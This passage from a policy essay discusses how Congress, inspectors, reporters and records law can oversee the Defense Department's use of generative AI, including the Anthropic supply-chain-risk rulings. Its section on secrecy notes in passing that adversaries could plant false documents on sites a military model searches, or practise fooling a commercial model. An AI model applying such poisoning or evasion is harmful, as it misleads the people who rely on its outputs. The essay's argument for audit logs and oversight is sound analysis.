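The Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the department's inspector general can go further, because they can examine records and interview staff over months. In 2023 the GAO reported that the department lacked department-wide guidance on buying AI. That was before GenAI.mil, and oversight also needs to cover how AI is used after it is bought. An audit in 2027 should pick a few dozen outputs that influenced a decision and follow each one from the prompt to the decision, noting who checked the output and what they checked it against.

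Congress can also require regular reports. Under the defence act for fiscal 2025, the department must report every year until 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A chatbot that summarises intelligence about a building isn't such a weapon, so it could fall outside the report. Most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, but the White House's rules exempt the Defense Department. Congress could fill the gap through the annual defence bill with a requirement such as this:

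> Each quarter, for every AI tool that contributes to target selection, the Secretary shall report the model and version, how many outputs reviewers sampled, and how many of those contained an error that could have changed a decision.

Since staff have used chatbots to draft reports to Congress, the committee should also ask who checked the figures.

### Records requests

Reporters can't issue subpoenas, but anyone can ask for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The department may withhold classified material, some internal drafts and personal details. A request for "all prompts about Iran" would fail, and would probably take years to do so. A narrow request for something dull has a better chance:

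> The standing instructions for every GenAI.mil agent that more than 100 people had used by 1 October 2026, and any test results for those agents.

Standing instructions would show whether an office told its agent to cite sources or flag conflicts. They are less likely than individual prompts to contain personal details, though some will describe sensitive work.

Outside oversight depends on someone having kept the prompts and replies. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any form if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and it is worth keeping as evidence of the agency's decisions or activities. That can include prompts and replies, but it doesn't make all of them permanent records. The National Archives lets agencies destroy short-lived and intermediate material once they no longer need it. An agency could normally destroy a request to fix the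 grammar in a memo, but it should keep a reply that identified a ship's cargo as nuclear parts, because that reply explains why commanders prepared to board the ship.

A useful record of chatbot use includes the prompt, the attached files, the model's version, the reply and the name of the person who accepted it. An office can't make up for a missing record by asking the question again, because the supplier may have replaced the model, and even the same model can give a different answer, as Jensen and colleagues found in their nuclear-crisis tests.

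Storage limits don't justify deleting the text. Stanley says Maven's users process 1.5 billion words each day on the top-secret network. That much text would fill about 9 gigabytes, or 3.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Protecting and searching the archive would cost far more than the drive, but the department already does both for other secret files.

Some logging already exists. Lin's order describes a safeguard in Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, that gives each prompt a risk score and records it. Anthropic can't see the scores, so an inspector would have to ask the department or the company that hosts the model for them.

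Record-keeping rules don't guarantee that records survive. In December 2025 the department's inspector general reported on Hegseth's use of Signal, a private messaging app, to discuss strikes in Yemen. Hegseth and his office had not kept the messages as official records, although the law required it, and investigators had to rely partly on a transcript a magazine had published.

### The department's own rules

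The department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In July 2026, Warren treated the directive as still in force and asked whether the department planned to change it and how it decides what is "appropriate". An earlier defence act requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive.

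The directive covers weapons, so it gives little guidance on a chatbot that condenses thirty reports into a page for the officer who picks the target. The rules that came with GenAI.mil mention targeting, but they reportedly permit it after "human validation" without defining how thorough that validation must be.

The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, including one that its methods should be traceable. But in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, in a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. An overseer should ask for a written answer on whether the 2020 principles still bind staff, because an office could reasonably wonder which definition of responsible AI to follow.

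An "any lawful use" standard is only as strict as the law. Warren points out that no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, so the main restraint is a policy that the department can rewrite. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in 2026 to require people to make military decisions that affect human lives and to ban AI from governing the use of nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2026 ordered the department to create a team to assess its AI models, with a common framework due by June 2027. The team's members would be good witnesses for a hearing.

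### The limits that suppliers set

Suppliers can restrict how the military uses their models, and Anthropic's dispute with the department shows to what extent. By early 2026 Anthropic had dropped most of its restrictions for military customers but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He said the company's limits on these uses came from knowing how the models fail. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

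The department replied that military decisions belong to the government. Michael, its technology chief, objected that Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time for permission to cross one of its limits. He also worried that the company could change how the model behaved during a war. When an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, Michael took it as a warning, but Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

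That is a good reason to buy from somebody else, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so. The lawsuits are about whether it could also label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The department used two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions count as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
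| Ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by 2–1 |
| What came next | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

Lin found that the department had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The department's written justification was a four-page memo, whose main claim was that Anthropic had a back door into the deployed model. Government lawyers had backed away from that claim before Lin's finding. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here." The e-mail suggests that Michael did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

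The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that the company's intentions were good, but held that the law applies to a supplier's actions whatever its motives. Anthropic couldn't alter a running model, but it shaped each new version, and the department could not use systems "trapped in amber", with no updates.

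Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was never meant to cover a supplier that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that the next company would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both opinions at length.

The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the department's systems for now. By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the other case, the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

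Anthropic can't see the military's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its terms. Neither side disputed this, and it is the most useful finding for an overseer. If an office had used Claude to sift Americans' data in bulk, the company might never have found out. The same problem probably affects other suppliers' models on closed networks. Publishing the contracts, as Warren asked, would show what the department promised, but an inspector would need the logs to check whether it kept its promises.

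### What the department should keep secret

The department has good reasons not to answer all six questions in public. An adversary that knows the exact model and version may be able to buy the commercial edition and practise fooling it. If the adversary also knows which websites the model searches, it can plant false documents there. A published list of the model's typical mistakes would show which kinds of camouflage work. Even a daily token count could reveal military activity, because a sudden jump on the top-secret network might mean staff were preparing an operation.

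The reasons for secrecy are strongest for current operations and weak for office work. Learning that an agent gets 3% of dates wrong in weekly reports gives nobody a military advantage. The department has already published the names of its suppliers. It could also publish yearly error rates for paperwork and, after a delay, figures on targeting. Cleared committee staff and the inspector general could see the versions, prompts and recent failures.

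The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide mistakes or spare an agency embarrassment. But an office can still avoid embarrassment by not taking photographs in the first place. After the coverage of the "WAR" prompt, a cautious press officer might well decide not to photograph screens at the next workshop, and the public would then know a little less about what staff do with the tool.

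Journalists can help by describing accurately what a disclosure shows. Presenting a weekly report as a war plan in a headline punishes an office for publishing a real prompt. Journalists still shouldn't play down serious errors in the hope of seeing more pictures, since the department was unlikely to volunteer those errors anyway.

Voluntary disclosure favors information that helps the government. The government released the figure of 2,000 targets because it helped in court, whereas unnamed sources disclosed the false report about the Chinese ship. If Congress required the same figures every quarter, the department would have to publish them even after a bad quarter.
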